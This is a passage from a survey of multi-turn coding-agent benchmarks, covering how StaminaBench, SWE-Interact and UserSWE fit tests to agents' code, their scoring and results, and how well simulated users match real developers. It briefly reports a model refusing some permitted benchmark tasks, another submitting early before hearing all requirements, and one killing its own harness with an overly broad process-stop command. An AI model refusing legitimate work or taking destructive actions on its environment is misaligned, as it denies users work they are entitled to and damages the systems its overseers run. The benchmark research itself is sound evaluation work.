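Finding a fault while the agent is still working is harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judge whether the agent had already passed the point where it could recover. Even when given the task's requirements, Sonnet identified only 28.8% of the cases where the agent had passed that point, and it gave a warning before that point in fewer than 9% of failures.

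These benchmarks test whether a model can identify the step or agent responsible for a failure within one task, not the round responsible in a coding chain, where the records are much longer. Saved workspaces can shorten the search. For a latent defect, the evaluator can run a targeted test on earlier versions of the code to find the round that introduced the fault, then give the model only that round's record. No such test exists for a poor design, so the evaluator has to replace the early code and see whether the later rounds go better.

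## How can the next instruction and its tests fit code that nobody wrote in advance?

Every agent in a dependent chain writes different code, so a designer who writes the later instructions and tests in advance can't know what code they will apply to. Suppose one agent exports orders with a function called `export_orders` and another uses a class called `OrderExporter`. A test that calls `export_orders` will fail on the second agent's code even if the export works. Sobal and colleagues explain that such small differences add up over a chain until the original tests no longer apply to correct code, which makes it hard to build long chains from a real project's history.

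Instructions can also fail to fit an agent's code, as when the complaint about a missing last day reaches an agent whose filter was right. A designer can adapt the messages and tests to each agent's code, but then the agents no longer take quite the same test. Three benchmarks from 2026 handle this conflict differently. StaminaBench fixes every request and tests only the software's external behaviour. SWE-Interact keeps the tests of existing tasks and has a simulated user steer each agent towards what those tests check. UserSWE fixes the facts that a simulated user may reveal and uses test results to help choose which fact comes next.

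### Tests generated from a specification

In StaminaBench, agents build a web server that stores records, such as a coffee roaster's batches and subscriptions, and then change it as many as 100 times. The tests send the server HTTP requests, the kind a browser sends to a website, and check only the replies, so the agent can organise its code in any way and, in principle, write it in any language.

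The benchmark has no reference code. It has a reference specification, a structured description of what the server should do, and each turn goes as follows:

1. A language model or a random sampler picks changes that are valid for the current specification, such as renaming a field.
2. The benchmark updates the specification and generates new tests from it.
3. The agent reads a description of the changes and edits its own code.
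4. The benchmark starts the agent's server and runs the tests.
5. If a test fails, the agent may get feedback and try again, up to a set number of times. If the server still fails, the chain ends.

Let $S_k$ be the specification after turn $k$, $a_k$ the changes and $d(a_k)$ their description. Leaving out the transcript,

$$S_k = \tau(S_{k-1}, a_k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_k = A(d(a_k), W_{k-1}),$$

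where $\tau$ applies the changes to the specification. The tests compare the agent's workspace $W_k$ with $S_k$. The choice of $a_k$ depends on the specification but never on the agent's code, so every agent gets the same requests. They fit the agent's code as long as that code matches the specification so far. After an unrepaired failure it may not, and the next request could be to rename a field that the agent never added. That is a good reason to end the chain there.

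Each turn includes five or six changes. In one turn for the coffee roaster, the agent had to rename `weight_kg` to `batch_weight_kg`, add two fields to subscriptions, change a length limit and count all batches. The first version of a server is run against 20 to 30 tests, and by turn 20 or 30 there are more than 100.

Testing the code from outside requires the agent to know every address, error code and format in advance, so the instructions are far more exact than a developer's usually are. One agent failed because it put the command that completes an order at `/order/{id}/action` instead of the required `/order/{id}/complete`. The instructions and the tests can also conflict. The agent's instructions assign error code 400 to an action on a record in the wrong state and 409 to one that fails some other condition, but Sobal and colleagues' description of the tests reverses the codes. One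 quoted error message lists either code as acceptable for a wrong state, so the real tests may accept both. If they don't, they fail agents that followed the instructions.

### What retries and error messages add

Sobal and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on 20 scenarios. Without feedback, GLM-5 did best, averaging 6.2 turns in a simple harness called Mini-SWE. Kimi K2.5 came next with 3.8. The count includes the initial build, so GLM-5 completed only about five sets of changes on average.

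Retries with error messages raised the number of turns by up to 12 times. GLM-5's results in the OpenCode harness show how much of that came from the messages:

| After a failed test | Turns passed | Implied success rate per turn |
|---|---|---|
| The chain ends | 4.5 | 82% |
| Two retries, told only that something failed | 10.7 | 91% |
| Two retries, with detailed error messages | 57.0 | 99% |

The last column is calculated as if the chance of success were the same in every turn. If GLM-5's attempts at a turn were independent and each had an 82% chance of success, three attempts would all fail less than 1% of the time. When the messages gave no details about the failure, it still failed about 9% of turns, so it seems to have repeatedly missed the same fault until it was given those details. Qwen3.5-122B likewise passed 39.4 turns with detailed messages and 2.8 without them.

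The detailed messages include the failed request, the actual reply and the reply the test expected. Few users report bugs that precisely, although a developer with a good set of tests could pass on the test output. Allowing more than five attempts per turn helped little, even for the strongest models.

The harness matters about as much as the model. With retries, GLM-5 passed 57.0 turns in OpenCode and 15.1 in Mini-SWE, although without retries it did slightly better in Mini-SWE. The stronger models passed up to six times as many turns in their best harness as in their worst. Harnesses from the models' own makers weren't reliably better. Besides the harness errors described earlier, Nemotron Super caused another in 11 of 20 scenarios by using too broad a search pattern to stop processes, which shut down OpenHands, the harness it was running in.

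These results cover one kind of software and no closed models. A full run with GPT-5.5 would have cost about $22,700.

### A user who inspects the agent's code

In SWE-Interact, Raghavendra and colleagues keep the original tests of 75 single-turn tasks and adapt the user's messages to the code the agent writes. A language model plays the user. It has the full task description and can search the agent's files but can't run the code. It opens with a vague request, and before sending each new requirement or correction, it looks at what the agent has built.

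In one task, the agent has to make a single network connection carry several independent streams of data. After the agent's first version, the simulated user asked for particular settings, then for six counters with exact names, then for a different way to call the function that opens a stream. The task's tests use this interface, so the simulated user makes them fit by steering each agent's code towards it. An agent with the full specification knows the interface before it writes any code, so part of the extra work in the interactive version is changing an interface that the agent had to guess.

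| Tasks solved | Full specification | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

Unlike the scores of the two leading models, Sonnet 4.6's score hardly dropped, and it moved from last place to third. But the interactive scores are close together, and Sonnet's 95% interval (13 to 26%) overlaps with Opus's (20 to 34%).

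The agents mostly found out what the user wanted. A language model judged that the final code of GPT 5.5 and both Claude models addressed more than 90% of the requirements on average. But a task counts as solved only if the final code passes the task's own checks. When a model labeled the causes of failures, technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, so it never received the remaining requirements. It could do this because the agent has to call a tool to get each message and decides for itself when to submit, whereas a real user could write again after the agent submitted.

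The model that plays the user also affects the scores. When Opus 4.7 played the user, GPT 5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. When GPT 5.5 played the user, GPT 5.5 solved 24.0% and Opus 4.8 solved 30.7%. As the user, GPT 5.5 sent more messages than Opus 4.7 and, for most agents, searched the agent's files four to five times as often. Each score comes from one run of 75 tasks, so chance could explain the reversal. The interactive scores in the table are averages over the two users, which makes them depend less on either one, but most benchmarks have only one user model.

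### Fixed facts, chosen to fit the code

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user less freedom. Of its 72 bug-fixing tasks, 50 come from single-turn benchmarks, and the other 22 each join two linked bug reports from a project's history. In those 22, the user mentions the second bug only after the agent has fixed the first.

For each task, the designers prepare a precise and a vague description of the problem, along with a correct and a wrong guess about its cause, which the user may reveal. They also draw the user's sequence of styles in advance, based on 13,530 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. If an export shows every date one day early, a clear user reports exactly that, while a vague one says that the export looks off. Either may guess correctly that the program converts the time zone twice, or wrongly blame the template. Every agent gets the same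 opening message and sequence of styles.

Only the choice of facts adapts to the agent. The tests run after every turn, and a language model then chooses what to tell the agent next. If the agent has asked a direct question, the model answers it. Otherwise it raises the most serious failure that a user would notice, then missing core behaviour, then edge cases. A second model, from another company, checks the verdict and the message before they take effect. It rewrote 41% of these decisions.

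An agent scores more if it finishes sooner. With a budget of $K$ turns, the length-discounted pass rate is

$$\text{LDPR} = \begin{cases} (K+1-k)/K & \text{if all tests pass,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the number of turns used. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half, so a question costs less than a failed edit. The budget is 5 turns for one bug and 8 for two. A single bug fixed in the first turn earns 1, in the third 0.6 and in the fifth 0.2.

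In one session, the user complained that a generated date couldn't be saved in a common text format, and the agent added an option to return the date as text. The user then asked for a choice of formats, and the agent added that too. The user didn't mention until the third turn that calls with an argument named `pattern` still failed. The agent added the argument, all the tests passed, and the session scored 0.6. Each of the first two answers did what the user asked, so the score partly reflects when the user named the argument.

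The four leading agents compare as follows, with the percentage of tasks solved within each number of turns:

| | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns | LDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 58.3 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 0.569 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 0.561 |

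Wu, Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranking changes with the number of turns. Fable leads after one turn, Astra leads after eight, and Opus leads at most turn budgets in between. But Astra finishes only one task ahead of Opus and Grok (59 against 58). No agent can finish the 22 two-bug tasks in one turn, so the highest possible score after one turn is 69.4%. Only those tasks continue after the fifth turn. Fable also refused some tasks, which count as failures.

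The clearest change is between Fable and Astra, with Fable solving 14 more tasks than Astra in the first turn and 4 fewer by the eighth. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 agents tested, the data reliably separate only five on first-turn results and five on final results, but 17 on LDPR.

Wu, Luo and colleagues also ran the four agents on 42 other tasks with the full description given at the start. Fable solved 78.6%, Opus 64.3%, Astra 61.9% and Grok 59.5%. The four rank differently on LDPR, with Opus first and Astra last, but the tasks also differ. The change in order within the 72 tasks is therefore better evidence that the number of turns matters.

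### Changing the tests to fit the code

Even when the user adapts, a test written for the developers' solution can fail on an agent's correct one. In one UserSWE task, the agent had to estimate a battery's charge from its voltage. Its function gave the right values, but the test failed because it referred to the function by the developers' name.

Wu, Luo and colleagues therefore let the judging model rewrite such a test. The agent gets credit, which they call an equivalent pass, if three conditions hold:

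- The new test passes on the agent's code, and so do the tests for existing behaviour.
- The new test fails on the original code, so it still detects the bug.
- The second model agrees that the new test checks the behaviour that the task requires.

For the battery, the new test kept every pair of input and expected output but found the function by the argument it takes. The published figures imply about 127 requests to rewrite a test, of which about 65 succeeded. Of the 62 that failed, 47 failed because the agent's code did not pass the new test or broke something else. The successful requests can have affected at most 8% of the 792 sessions.

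The third condition depends on a model's judgement, and the second model isn't always strict. It approved one new test even though it noted that some of the original checks were missing. Two agents on the same task may also get slightly different tests. But if the tests weren't rewritten, an agent could lose credit for choosing a different name from the one they expect.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues rely on tests even less in SWE-Together. Before any agent runs, a language model writes a list of goals for each recorded session. A judging model then checks each agent's final code against the list, using searches and test runs. This lets agents choose any design, but a list drawn from a conversation can include goals that code can't meet. Code from the recorded sessions reached the passing score in only 78% of the 93 tasks where the researchers could extract it. About 35% of the goals it missed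 were things like answering a question or explaining a change.

### Why more turns lower some scores and raise others

Scores fall with more turns in some benchmarks and rise in others because a turn can bring new obligations, new information or another chance to repair the code:

| | What another turn brings | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| StaminaBench, new changes | More requirements, with the old ones still in force | Fewer chains survive |
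| StaminaBench, retry | Error messages about a failure | More chains survive |
| SWE-Interact | Requirements that the comparison agent had from the start | Lower than with the full specification |
| UserSWE, one bug | Facts about what still fails | More tasks solved |

An agent that meets each new set of requirements 80% of the time meets five sets in a row 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). If the task stays the same and an agent has a 30% chance of fixing the code in each turn, it succeeds within five turns 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$). An agent can therefore do well on one kind of task and badly on the other.

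The benchmarks also differ in scoring. A UserSWE session ends as soon as all the tests pass, so an agent can't lose a task by breaking it later, and the share of tasks solved can only rise with the number of turns. In StaminaBench the chain continues after a success, and the agent has to keep everything working. SWE-Interact runs the tests only at the end, so its results don't show whether the code met all the requirements revealed so far at any earlier point. Running the tests for those requirements after each message would show this.

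In UserSWE's two-bug tasks, the agent gets help with the first bug and then has to fix a second without undoing the first fix. Reporting results separately for one-bug and two-bug tasks would show whether some agents mainly gain from help while others are better at keeping old fixes intact.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The simulated users in these benchmarks are based on real sessions, but only from some kinds of developers. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects recorded sessions containing more than 229,000 user messages from over 700 public projects. The developers it recorded chose to install the recording software and work on open-source code, so they may differ from company programmers. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled their user on the most common type in SWE-chat, a developer who writes short messages and is fussy about details. SWE-Together took 48 of its 109 tasks from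 SWE-chat. UserSWE's styles come from users of a single company's assistant. *SWE-Journey* (2026) bases its four types of user on real interactions.

Human readers struggled to tell SWE-Together's simulated user from a real one. Wu, Zhao and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user. The annotators mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulated user conveyed only 71 to 74% of what the original user had asked for, depending on the agent. That range is narrow enough to compare agents fairly, though all of them worked from incomplete requests.

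Stronger agents also needed fewer corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 per session and MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between corrections and success was −0.92. This comes partly from the setup, since the simulated user sends corrections when the agent gets something wrong.

A user can sound real and still react wrongly to a new agent. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested this on 89 recorded sessions. In each one, the real developer had objected to something the agent did, such as saving a change too early. They replayed the session with one agent told to repeat such actions and another told to avoid them. A good simulated user should make things easier for the agent that avoids them. They scored each agent on the goals it met and the number of messages it needed, and counted how often the better-behaved agent came out ahead:

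| Simulated user | Similarity to the real replies (0 to 100) | Better-behaved agent ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 66.3% |

Only the last result is reliably better than chance. SWE-Together's simulated user follows a script of the recorded messages, and when a new agent took a different path, none of those messages fitted. In 96% of its replays, the simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real developer had stepped in. In 70% of its replays, SWE-Interact's simulated user asked for work that the real developer had never requested, and SWE-WhatIf's did so in 52%.

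Kim and colleagues designed the simulated user that did best, and they ran the other two under different conditions from the original studies. For example, they gave SWE-Interact's user a list of requirements taken from their own analysis of each session. The comparison may therefore understate how well the other two do in their own benchmarks. In a separate study, 16 developers read replays of their own sessions and judged that 49% of the replies from SWE-WhatIf's user sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

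Coding agents may rank differently when a user's requests respond to what happens during the session. Kim and colleagues split 58 tasks by whether any request depended on such an event, such as a failed test. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on the 35 tasks without these requests and fourth on the 23 with them, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from fourth to first. The result needs repeating because the groups are small and each task had only one run. If it holds, benchmarks with instructions written entirely in advance could favour different agents from benchmarks in which the user reacts to the agent's work.

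Direct comparisons between simulated users and people come from customer service, where the tasks are much shorter. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks, and compared them with 31 models playing the same role. The models gave too much information at the start, cooperated too readily and seldom objected to mistakes. Agents succeeded more often with the models than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

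*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users in the shop tasks made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English than for other speakers. Success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

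It isn't clear whether simulated users make coding benchmarks too easy or too hard. Users who cooperate too much would raise scores, while SWE-Interact's extra demands would lower them. In UserSWE, replacing the user's changing styles with a user who was always clear and right about the cause raised GPT-6-Astra's LDPR from 0.580 to 0.656 but lowered Kimi-K3's from 0.470 to 0.428. None of these coding studies compared real developers with simulated ones on the same tasks and agents, as Zhou and colleagues did for customer service. In SWE-Interact, changing the model that played the user moved Opus 4.8's score by 8 points, so a lead of less than 8 points with a single simulated user is weak evidence that one agent works better with people than another.
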